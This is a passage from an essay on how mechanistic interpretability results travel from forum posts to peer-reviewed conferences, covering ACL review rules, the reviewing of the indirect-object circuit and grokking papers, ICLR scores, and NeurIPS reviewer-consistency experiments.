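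Publicity also makes it harder to find qualified reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper. ACL (2024) cautioned authors against overpublicizing their work for this reason, and ACL Rolling Review gives priority to such reviewers. They may be scarce for a circuits paper, since many of the specialists read the same few websites. Pranav and colleagues found that reviewers who knew the authors gave higher scores to papers from the most productive institutions.

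### From forum post to conference

The anonymity period affected when readers could see a result. Authors can now post a paper on the day they submit it, so the length of review determines only how long they wait for a decision. The table shows how far apart posting and decision can be for three well-known MI results, with ACL's 2026 calendar in the last row for comparison.

| Work or calendar | Starting point | Preprint | Decision | Main conference |
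|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, NeurIPS 2024 | Forum post, April 27, 2024 | June 18 (52 days) | September 25 (151 days) | December 10 (227 days) |
| Sparse autoencoders (Cunningham and colleagues), ICLR 2024 | Preprint, September 2023 | Same date | January 2024 (about 4 months) | May 2024 (about 8 months) |
| Induction heads | Web essay, March 2022 | September 2022 (about 6 months) | None | None |
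| ACL 2026 | Submission, January 5, 2026 | Any time | April 4 (89 days) | July 5 (181 days) |

Arditi and colleagues previewed the refusal direction in a forum post in April, 151 days before NeurIPS accepted their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They spent some of that time finishing the paper, and 126 days passed between the submission deadline and the decision. They presented the paper at the conference in December, more than seven months after the post.

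The sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper has a longer history than its row shows. Lee Sharkey, one of its authors, posted a forum report on SAEs with two colleagues in December 2022, 13 months before ICLR accepted the later paper. The two texts describe different experiments, so the 13 months reflect the age of the research idea more than that of the result. The induction-head report became one of the best-known works in the field without appearing at a conference.

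Authors today can expect to wait about as long for ACL's reviews as the table suggests. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Dates and Venues*, authors in the October 2026 cycle submitted by October 12, reviewers had until November 16, and authors could respond in the last week of November. The meta-reviews are due on December 17, 66 days after the submission deadline. Authors then have until December 23 to commit their papers to NAACL 2027.

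Revising and resubmitting a paper roughly doubles the wait. Authors who submitted on May 25, 2026 got their meta-reviews on July 30 and had four days to revise for the next cycle. Meta-reviews for that cycle arrived on October 8, 136 days after the first submission. ARR also lengthened its cycles from eight weeks to ten in May 2025 to give reviewers and authors more reasonable deadlines.

The number of submissions makes it hard to speed up review. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) and an accompanying letter to authors describe a system under severe strain. ARR received 10,518 submissions in January 2026 and 17,087 in May, while the number of qualified area chairs rose from 1,415 to 1,424.

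ACL (2026) has set the submission deadline for its next annual meeting at January 4, 2027, and the main conference begins 228 days later, on August 20. The refusal work took almost exactly as long to get from forum post to NeurIPS. On the 2026 calendar, the old rule would have barred new signed posts for 120 days, from December 5 to April 4. Authors can now use those months to collect comments and correct mistakes in public.

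### Credit when a post comes first

Under ACL's general principle on citation, authors should cite all relevant earlier work, regardless of when and how it came out, and must credit anything that influenced them. This covers blog posts, but ACL gives refereed publications priority, and the details of its rules weaken the position of researchers who publish only on a forum.

Suppose a researcher describes a circuit in a forum post in January, and another team submits a paper on the same circuit to ARR in October. ACL requires the team to cite the post if they read it and found it useful, but excuses them if they never saw it, because authors need not know about all unpublished work. If the January result had been a conference paper, ACL would have expected them to know about it. ACL asks reviewers who know of the post to tell the authors about it, but generally not to penalize them for omitting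 it. The forum author's credit therefore depends on what the second team read and whether they admit it, and reviewers can seldom check either.

If a blog post appeared less than three months before a paper's submission deadline, ACL treats the two as contemporaneous. The team submitting the paper does not have to run experiments comparing them, and reviewers should ignore the post when judging novelty unless they have evidence that it influenced the paper. Both teams can then publish the same finding. This protects a slow, careful team from losing its paper to a quick post, and it means posting first does not secure a claim to the finding.

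ACL's instructions differ on how to treat a post older than three months. Under its general guidelines, reviewers should use everything they know about the subject, wherever they learned it, so the January post could count against the October paper's novelty. ACL Rolling Review treats a missing reference as a weakness only if the earlier work was published at least three months before the deadline, and it adds that publishing is "not the same as 'put on arXiv'". Otherwise the reviewer should only suggest the citation. Some reviewers apparently ask for more. One of Pranav and colleagues' respondents complained that reviewers expected authors to comment on every new arXiv paper.

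Some posts have nevertheless received lasting credit in refereed work. In 2020, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist described the logit lens on LessWrong. A transformer normally turns its internal activity into scores for the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to the activity after an earlier layer, which gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post under the blogger's pseudonym, in the same parenthesis as peer-reviewed papers by Geva and colleagues and by Chuang and colleagues.

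The logit lens is a favorable case, though, because it had become a standard tool and because Saphra and Wiegreffe, who were writing a history of the field, looked for informal sources and even cited tweets. A citation study can't easily correct for this. *From Insights to Actions*, the bibliometric study of ACL and EMNLP, could examine the references that authors included, but not the ideas they borrowed from forum posts without mentioning the source.

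Even a cited post can disappear from the record once a more formal version exists. ACL tells authors to cite the refereed publication in addition to a preprint or instead of it. Saphra and Wiegreffe show a similar preference for preprints over posts, citing the refusal work as an arXiv preprint and leaving out the forum post. Arditi and colleagues still get the credit, but a reader of that reference list would date their result to June instead of April. Saphra and Wiegreffe also give an arXiv number for Anthropic's paper on superposition but describe the company's 2023 SAE essay as a "Transformer Circuits Thread Blogpost", although both came from the same website. A database that indexes preprints but not blogs would record only the superposition paper.

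### What counts for a career

Forum posts count for little when conferences choose reviewers. The criteria NeurIPS listed for volunteer reviewers for its 2025 conference were a doctorate, first-author papers at recognized venues, citations of those papers, previous reviewing, and at least four peer-reviewed papers, which could include workshop papers. Volunteers did not have to meet every criterion, but none of the criteria covered forum posts, however influential.

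This is now a practical problem for authors too, because the researchers who can vouch for a submission under ARR's new rules qualify mainly through past publications. People with an excellent reviewing record can apply for an exception, and ARR plans to match newcomers with mentors. Submissions without a qualified researcher to vouch for them enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity, and ARR rejects those not drawn without reading them. A group known only for its forum posts must therefore find an established researcher or enter the lottery. In May 2026, 38% of submissions came from authors with no available publication record.

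In some countries, even an ACL paper may do little for a researcher's promotion. Several of Pranav and colleagues' interviewees from the Global South said that their universities base promotion on journal articles, especially those indexed by the database Scopus. An interviewee from India said that professors discouraged conference submissions for this reason, and one from Latin America wanted ARR to seek Scopus indexing so that its papers would count. These universities would presumably value a forum post even less. These accounts come from a handful of people and concern NLP as a whole, and they don't show how hiring committees elsewhere treat a candidate with popular posts and few papers.

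MI researchers also have career routes outside universities. Arditi and colleagues did the refusal work in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the program a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. They also mention millions of dollars in MI grants from charities associated with effective altruism. Mentors and grantmakers who read the forums may well value a good post, but Saphra and Wiegreffe don't examine how either group chooses people.

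### What authors must report and what reviewers may demand

Publishing through ACL gives authors credit, but it also requires things of them that no forum does. The rules most relevant to reproducibility are in the Responsible NLP checklist, which authors must complete for every submission. It covers matters such as the use of AI tools and the treatment of human annotators, and reviewers can consult it when the paper doesn't explain how to repeat an experiment. Since EMNLP 2025, the proceedings have included the checklists with the papers, so readers can see the answers too.

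ARR asks reviewers whether a paper contains enough detail for someone else to run the same experiment and get roughly the same results. A paper on activation patching, for example, would have to include the corrupted texts and the measure of success. Reviewers also consider how the authors chose their settings and whether they will release code and data, though authors may withhold code if they give a good reason.

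ARR does not require reviewers to run anything, so a high reproducibility score means only that a reviewer thought the experiment could be repeated, which is much weaker evidence than someone repeating it. The score also doesn't measure whether the finding would hold in another model or after a fresh implementation. ARR complains that some authors answer "yes" to every checklist question, including those that don't apply to their work, and it lists misleading checklists among the common reasons for rejecting papers without full review.

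Other rules concern how authors qualify their claims. Since the December 2023 cycle, ARR has required every paper to have a section titled "Limitations" and rejects papers without one. The section doesn't count toward the page limit, so authors don't lose space by being frank. It should explain what readers need to consider when interpreting the findings, for example that the authors chose a model because it was convenient or that something else could have produced the result. ARR also tells reviewers not to cite these admissions as reasons to reject the paper. Without that instruction, a hostile reviewer could easily use an honest limitations section to argue for rejection.

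Reviewers should also check whether the claims go beyond the evidence. ARR's list of common problems includes presenting speculation as a conclusion, omitting statistical tests and drawing conclusions about language models in general from models of one size. The last is a particular risk for circuits research, which often studies one small model in detail. A team that receives this objection can test more models or narrow its claim.

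ARR's guidelines allow authors to make a narrower claim instead of adding experiments. According to the guidelines, an extra experiment is always possible, but a paper needs only enough evidence to support what it claims. A reviewer who insists on more must explain why the claim depends on it. Anthropic's small study of similar-looking features could in principle meet this standard. ARR also accepts four-page short papers with one focused contribution, and it welcomes negative results and failed reproductions. The single-circuit articles in Distill's Circuits thread might have suited the short-paper format.

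Reviewers score soundness and excitement separately, and both scores affect the overall recommendation. They must justify a low soundness score in the review, but they can give a low excitement score as a matter of taste. Authors who describe a small result accurately may therefore satisfy every rule on calibration and still get a lower recommendation than authors who make theirs sound important.

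## How circuits papers fared with conference reviewers

The best-documented reviews of circuits papers come from ICLR, because ACL's reviews are private and some of the most influential web essays were never peer reviewed. Most of them concern authors who chose to submit their work to a conference and had it accepted. These reviews can illustrate what a good reviewer is able to improve, but not how often reviewers do so.

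*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, has the fullest record. It appeared at ICLR 2023 and describes a circuit that helps a small language model choose between two names.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the researchers called the task indirect object identification. They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model's logit difference (the score for the indirect object minus the score for the subject) averaged 3.56, and the indirect object scored higher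 99.3% of the time.

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occur twice, and saying the one left. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Four others, called S-inhibition heads, use that information to stop later heads from attending to "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to.

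The researchers found these heads by working backward from the output. They first looked for heads that directly change the final scores, then for heads that change where those heads attend, and so on. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for everything that comes after it, which mixes the head's direct influence on a later component with its influence through other heads. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the output only along chosen routes, a technique they named path patching.

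They also tested what the heads do. When they simulated a name mover head attending to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of trials, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. Induction heads also take part, but here they help identify a repeated name instead of predicting what follows it.

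When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do something else, had taken over, and the researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. This is a problem for anyone who relies on ablation, since a component can produce most of an effect and still appear dispensable when it is removed.

The complete circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, and these fall into seven classes. The paper puts the circuit's size at 1.1% because it counts each head separately at each position in the sentence. Both figures are correct, but the paper's figure makes the circuit sound much more selective.

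### Three tests of the circuit

Finding heads that matter is easier than showing that they are the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests, all based on the average logit difference, written F(M) for the full model M and F(C) for the circuit C running alone. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three different names. No name occurs twice in those sentences, so the averages contain no information about which name to rule out.

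The faithfulness test measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, and a faithful circuit should have a small |F(M) − F(C)|. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness alone can mislead. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that do the same job, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score and miss half of the mechanism. The completeness test exposes this by removing the same set of components K from both the circuit and the model. For every choice of K,

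|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, if K is the circuit that the researcher found, nothing useful remains in C, while the model carries on with its second circuit, and the gap is large.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, even counting only whole heads, so the researchers couldn't test every K. Instead, they sampled sets at random, removed whole classes of heads, and ran a search that built a set step by step to find the largest gap it could. The first two methods found only small gaps. The search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, and the paper reports this failure openly.

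The minimality test checks whether every component in the circuit is needed. For each component v, the researchers looked for a set K such that removing v as well as K clearly changes F. Every component passed, but the bar was low, since some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score, shows why the extra tests were necessary. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the circuit the authors preferred. But it did worse when they removed whole classes of heads, because the model had backups and the simpler circuit did not. Both circuits did badly against the worst-case search.

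The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone was not responsible. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

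The arXiv preprint of November 1, 2022 already included all these tests, and it came out before the authors could have seen an ICLR review. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later turned similar criteria into formal statistical tests.

### What the reviewers changed, and what they did not

On ICLR's conference page, the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit of 28 heads and says the task "requires logical reasoning". Wang and colleagues used nearly the same abstract for a NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety. The arXiv abstract gives 26 heads and does not mention logical reasoning. It also says the work is "pointing toward" opportunities to study larger models, rather than "opening" them. At first glance, these differences seem to show the reviewers' influence.

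The dates rule out skeptical reviewers as the reason the authors toned down their claims. NeurIPS (2022) suggested September 22 as the deadline for workshop papers. ICLR took abstracts until September 21 and full papers until September 28, and did not release reviews until November 5.

| Version of the abstract | Probable date of the text | Heads | "Requires logical reasoning"? |
|---|---|---|---|
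| ICLR conference page | September 2022 | 28 | Yes |
| NeurIPS workshop | September 2022 | 28 | Yes |
| arXiv preprint | By November 1, 2022 | 26 | No |

The web page for the May 2023 conference apparently kept the abstract that the authors had submitted the previous September. The more cautious text came out four days before ICLR's reviewers could have influenced it. Workshop reviewers may have contributed to the change, since workshops had to send decisions by October 20. The authors may also have changed their minds after further experiments, or after hearing from the eleven people they thank for feedback. Conference review therefore shouldn't be credited with every improvement between a first draft and a published paper.

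The better evidence for the reviewers' influence is an account that Lawrence Chan later wrote for LessWrong's annual review. Chan was one of those eleven people and also helped the authors answer the reviews. One ICLR reviewer had noticed that the paper defined its task misleadingly. The authors wrote that the sentence about the store should be completed with "Mary", which suggests that their circuit explains why the model says "Mary", but it explains only why the model prefers "Mary" to "John".

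The two claims are quite different. On average, the model gave the indirect object a probability of only 49%. A component that raises the scores of both names by 2 makes both likelier continuations but leaves the logit difference unchanged. A circuit found by following the logit difference can therefore leave out the components that make the model predict a name at all. The preprint disclosed both the 99.3% and the 49%, but readers who relied on the definition could still easily have misunderstood what the paper had explained.

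According to Chan, the authors clarified the definition only near the end of the review process, thanks to this reviewer, and the process also considerably softened other strong claims. ICLR's program chairs summarized the reviewers' main concerns as a thin limitations section and a few overstated or poorly supported claims. They asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and substantial rewriting. The reviewers evidently wanted more than the preprint had offered. In it, the authors had admitted that they did not understand several components, including the network layers between the attention layers, and that GPT-2 small was far smaller than the best models of the time. They had also listed some checks they had skipped for lack of time.

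Chan called the reviewer's criticism impressive and gave it as one reason for thinking better of academic peer review. This praise is fairly strong testimony, because Chan was on the authors' side of the argument and had little reason to flatter a critic. But it concerns only one reviewer, who was unusually careful and raised further objections after reading the authors' reply. The timetable also helped, since ICLR let authors upload revised papers until November 18, kept the discussion open until December 12, and collected final versions on March 1, 2023.

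### When averages agree and predictions do not

The same reviewer raised a more technical objection, which applies to all three of the paper's tests. Each test compares averages over many sentences, and a circuit can match a model's average while getting individual sentences wrong.

Take two invented prompts. The model's logit differences are 4 and 2, and the circuit's are 1 and 5.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
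|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Circuit | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Size of the error | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The faithfulness gap is |3 − 3| = 0, a perfect score, even though the circuit is wrong by 3 on each prompt, as much as the average effect it is supposed to explain. The model is more confident on the first prompt, but the circuit is more confident on the second. The paper's measure compares averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The alternative is to measure the error on each prompt and then average the errors.

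Chan reported, without giving a figure, that the published circuit does not perform well on this second measure, but defended the original choice. If the aim is to explain why a model is good at something, the variation between prompts may be mostly noise, which a fair explanation need not reproduce. The variation is harder to ignore if the aim is to explain why the model sometimes fails. The objection therefore limits what an 87% score means, without refuting the circuit.

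Chan had a further worry about such percentages, which applies to circuits work in general. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10, a full model gets this down to 2.1, and the part of the model that researchers have explained gets it down to 2.6. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The explained part recovers

(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 93.7%

of the improvement, which sounds nearly complete. But the last half point is the hardest to gain. A loss of 2.6 might be what a model a hundred or a thousand times smaller would achieve. If so, the researchers may have explained what a small model can do and missed whatever makes the large one better.

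### What the forum added after the review

The authors also published a companion post on LessWrong, in which they were franker about their mistakes than in the paper. In early versions of the work, they disabled heads by replacing their output with an average over sentences from the same template. Every one of those sentences contained a repeated name, so the average still gave later heads the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. As a result, the heads that detect repetition seemed hardly to matter. The authors found the problem themselves and switched to sentences with three different names. They justify the new method in a few lines of the preprint. In the post, they explain how the old one misled them, which is more useful to anyone about to try the same experiment.

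Forum readers left praise and questions. One noticed that an example sentence repeated the wrong name, and the authors corrected it. The same reader asked about a remark that the circuit might differ subtly from template to template, raising much the same weakness as the ICLR reviewer had. The authors had noticed that the model's logit difference varied by about 40% around its average, and they had no good explanation for this. They agreed with the reader that their circuit was incomplete in this sense, since they had always averaged over all the sentences.

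The most serious challenge came later from Alexandre Variengien, a co-author, in a comment under the post. He retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood had developed partly in response to this paper. The method replaces a component's output with its output on other real inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the explanation is right, the model should behave the same after all the swaps. This test is harder to pass than the original one because the explanation has to specify which information travels along which route.

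Variengien ran two versions. The more lenient one left the layers between the attention layers alone, since the paper had not tried to explain them. Among the attention heads, it preserved only those in the circuit, with the inputs and positions shown in the paper's diagram. The logit difference fell to 1.85, about 50% of the original. The stricter version also restricted the routes through the other layers, and the logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%.

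The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the lenient version and 64 in the strict one. If the lenient scores followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would have ranked the wrong name higher on about one prompt in five, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the full model. Some of the variation was there to begin with, as the authors had acknowledged. Keeping half of the effect under such heavy interference suggests that the circuit captures something real, though half is still far below 87%.

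ICLR's reviewers had not supplied this test, and Chan thought it unfair to hold its absence against the paper, because the paper's results had inspired the method. The case shows an advantage of leaving a discussion open, since Variengien could add a damaging result in a few paragraphs directly below the original claims. But a reader who finds the paper through ICLR has no particular reason to look there.

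In the annual review, Chan gave the paper a 4, praising it as one of the first attempts to explain a nontrivial behavior in a real language model but criticizing its presentation and its incomplete circuit. Neel Nanda gave it a 9 and called it a favorite interpretability paper of 2022, but did not find it easy to read and usually sent people to other resources to learn the techniques. Nanda guessed that trying to conform to peer review had made the paper somewhat worse.

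That guess is plausible. Academic conventions favor compact notation and defensive qualifications, and conference papers have page limits. But the preprint was dense before the reviews arrived, so the reviewers' requests can't be the main cause, though the authors may have written it that way because they expected reviewers to want it. A clearer definition of the task must have helped some readers, and the companion post gave newcomers an easier introduction.

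### A forum post that became a conference paper

Nanda had taken a forum project through review at ICLR. The project was about grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns to handle unseen ones. Nanda worked out how one such network adds numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and published the result as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, with a notebook of code and interactive graphics.

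The network had learned to treat each number as an angle. To add a and b, it can use the school formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w sets how far each step turns around the circle. Adding numbers becomes turning through one angle and then another, and the wrapping around comes for free. Once Nanda knew the method, it was possible to measure how much of it the network had learned at each stage of training. The network turned out to be building the general method gradually, well before its performance on new examples suddenly improved.

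Forum readers read the post closely. One noticed that it described the network's error on unseen data as "low" where it should have said "high". Another argued that the sudden change was an artifact of the particular training procedure and would disappear under a simpler one. In January 2023 this commenter added a note withdrawing the argument because it rested on a false assumption. Few reviewers get the chance to correct themselves in public like this, but anyone who read the thread before the correction may have believed the argument.

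Nanda, Chan and colleagues rewrote their work for ICLR 2023 as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The conference accepted the paper and placed it in the top quarter of accepted submissions. ICLR accepted 1,575 of 4,955 submissions that year, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, a compilation of conference statistics.

In a later review of the project, Nanda said that preparing the ICLR submission had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer. It had also pushed some of the more interesting speculation into an appendix. That arguably made the paper's claims better calibrated, because readers can see that the speculation is not part of the main result, though it is a loss for readers looking for new ideas.

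Nanda found the process tedious and irritating, and credited Chan with almost all of the work it required. This makes it hard to separate the effect of peer review from that of a skilled new co-author. Chan might have improved the work just as much without a conference deadline, or might never have spent the time on it.

Nanda thought that acceptance had made the work seem more legitimate and easier to cite. But Nanda also thought that publication probably accounted for less than half of the work's benefit in drawing people into the field, and that going viral on Twitter had mattered much more for making people aware of it. Nanda had no firm view on whether the submission had been worth the trouble. Chan was more positive, and thought the two ICLR papers had helped build the field's legitimacy and academic interest in it.

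### An accepted paper with a bug

Reviewers who recognize a good idea may still miss a faulty experiment. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set out to automate the slow manual search that had produced circuits like the one for identifying indirect objects. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and tests its connections by activation patching. It repeatedly removes connections that barely affect the output, until only a small circuit is left.

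Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already found by hand. This circuit helps the model pick a later year when completing a phrase about a span of time. They reported that ACDC recovered all five types of component in the circuit. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which the earlier researchers had identified. This is good evidence that ACDC did not pick up irrelevant connections in this case. It doesn't prove that ACDC would find the right circuit where nobody knows the answer, since they could check it only against circuits that earlier researchers had considered correct.

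NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2023 and made it a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. Conmy and colleagues announced this in an October 7 update to their preprint and added that they were preparing a new manuscript to fix a bug. The bug concerned the "very low" performance of something they abbreviated as 16H, apparently one of the older methods they compared with their own. They posted another version on October 28.

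If 16H was indeed a competing method, the bug made it look worse than it was. Authors seldom look as hard for an error behind a rival method's poor result as behind their own, so outside checks on comparisons are very valuable. Reviewers could have found the number suspicious, but they would have had to run the code to trace it to a bug, and conferences rarely expect that. The authors could disclose the problem at once on the preprint server. Otherwise, readers might not have learned of it until the final conference version, and might have missed the change even then.

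### Scores for less famous papers

The papers described so far all succeeded. Alice Rigg's informal list of reviewers' scores for interpretability submissions to ICLR 2025 gives a wider view. ICLR's reviewers rate papers from 1 to 10, where 3 means reject and 8 means accept. The table shows their initial scores, which they could still change after the authors responded. Every title mentions circuits except that of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper at the top.

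| ICLR 2025 submission | First scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | 3, 10, 8, 8, 10 | 7.80 |
| *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* | 6, 8, 6, 5 | 6.25 |
| *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* | 3, 8, 6, 6 | 5.75 |
| *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* | 5, 6, 3 | 4.67 |
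| *Understanding and Enhancing Context-Augmented Language Models Through Mechanistic Circuits* | 5, 5, 5, 3 | 4.50 |
| *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 4.00 |
| *Mechanistic Insights* | 3, 3, 8, 1 | 3.75 |
| *Unveiling Language Skills under Circuits* | 3, 5, 3 | 3.67 |
| *Circuit Compositions* | Rejected without review | None |

Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Statistics* reports that accepted papers averaged 6.44 in 2024 and 6.59 in 2023, while rejected papers averaged 4.73 and 4.63. By that standard, five of the seven circuits papers with scores had initial scores typical of rejected papers. Rigg searched by keyword and selected papers by hand, so this is not a representative sample of the field. It does show that reviewers did not always favor circuits papers once the approach had become familiar.

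The top paper, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, came from OpenAI. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs that keep only a fixed number of their strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero. Researchers can then set the number of active features directly instead of adjusting a penalty until they get the number they want. The method also addressed dead features, a problem for which Anthropic had briefly recommended ghost grads.

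One of the five reviewers gave Gao and colleagues' paper a 3, while two gave it the highest possible score. The average was 7.8, and ICLR accepted the paper as an oral, the conference's most prominent format. If the only reviewers had been the dissenter and the two who gave it an 8, the average would have been 6.33 and the paper would have looked borderline. Less celebrated papers also depend on which reviewers they get, and a single low score is more likely to get them rejected.

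Reviewers disagreed even more about *Mechanistic Insights*, which studied how circuits change when the input changes or the model is trained further. One reviewer recommended acceptance with an 8, and another gave it a 1, the lowest possible score. Its average of 3.75 was below that of any paper ICLR had accepted in 2023, so the authors would have needed to persuade several reviewers to raise their scores. The scores alone can't show which reviewer was right. The first may have cared more about the question and the second about the execution, or one of them may have misread the paper.

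*Circuit Compositions* is the clearest case of rejection. ICLR desk-rejected it, meaning the organizers turned it down before any reviewer wrote a report. Conferences do this for breaches of the rules on formatting, length or anonymity, as well as for papers that are plainly unsuitable. The rejection is therefore little evidence of how reviewers judge circuits, and it should not be counted as a scientific judgment against the work.

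### A circuits paper at BlackboxNLP

Circuits research did reach the ACL community's own workshop. The seminar notes of Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, set ACDC beside a faster rival by Syed and colleagues, which appeared at BlackboxNLP in 2024. The rival method, attribution patching, avoids running the network again for every component. It estimates the effect of patching component k as

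Δ(k) ≈ (clean output of k − corrupted output of k) · (gradient of F with respect to k's output).

The gradient measures how quickly F changes when the component's output changes slightly. Researchers can calculate it for all components at once, so they need only two ordinary runs and one backward calculation instead of thousands of separate patching experiments. The results are less accurate because the formula assumes that F changes at a constant rate between the corrupted output and the clean one, which is often untrue in a network with many nonlinear functions.

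The BlackboxNLP workshop accepted Syed and colleagues' *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which kept the unqualified claim in its title. The reviewers may well have asked on which tasks and by which measure the method did better, and whether an approximation could really beat the experiment it approximates, but readers can see only the outcome.

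## What measurements of peer review show

The public reviews of circuits papers come from a small number of submissions. Conference organizers have studied reviewing on a much larger scale by experimenting on their own reviewers and analyzing conference records. Most of their data cover machine learning or NLP as a whole, of which interpretability is a small part. The data are also better evidence of whether reviewers agree with each other than of whether they are right.

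### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examines the results of the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second. The 2021 chairs used more papers and kept the experiment secret from the reviewers.

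| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The random rate shows how much disagreement to expect from committees with no judgment at all. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. If each had drawn lots at that rate, the chance that exactly one of them would accept a given paper would have been

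2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%.

The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. Most of their agreement was about which papers to reject. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time, but when one accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

Many disagreements concerned borderline papers. The senior reviewers had marked some decisions as ones that could easily go the other way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these cases as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions unanimously.

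Honors were even less consistent than acceptances. One committee recommended 29 papers as talks or spotlights and the other 25, but they agreed on only three. The spotlight that NeurIPS gave the paper on automated circuit discovery is therefore weak evidence that a second committee would have honored it.

Both experiments have weaknesses. The 2014 experiment had so few accepted papers that Cortes and Lawrence could only estimate that a second committee would also have accepted between 38% and 62% of them. In 2021, authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing their reviews, and the table counts these as rejected by both committees. Without them, the disagreement rate would be 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that gave their paper the higher average score, and for 50 papers they replied only to that committee.

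Cortes and Lawrence also tried to find out where the inconsistency came from. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper.

The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for leniency, about half of the variation came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Two competent people can disagree about whether a result is interesting, so these differences don't necessarily reflect carelessness. ICLR reviewers gave one circuits paper an 8 and a 1, which is an extreme case of a normal pattern.

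Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that they are right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree perfectly. They tested the decisions against later citations, an imperfect test because citations measure influence and a wrong paper can be influential. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable correlation with citations seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones.

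Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the experiments, but the disagreement rate hardly changed. This is evidence against the common complaint that growth had made reviewing more random, at least up to 2021. Both experiments took place before reviewers had chatbots that could write a plausible review, so their results don't describe reviewing today.

### A trial of AI feedback at ICLR

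By late 2024, ICLR was using a language model to give reviewers feedback on their reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer posted one of these, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could send the reviewer private suggestions. These covered how to make vague criticisms specific, which passages might already answer a question, and which remarks were rude. Reviewers could ignore them.

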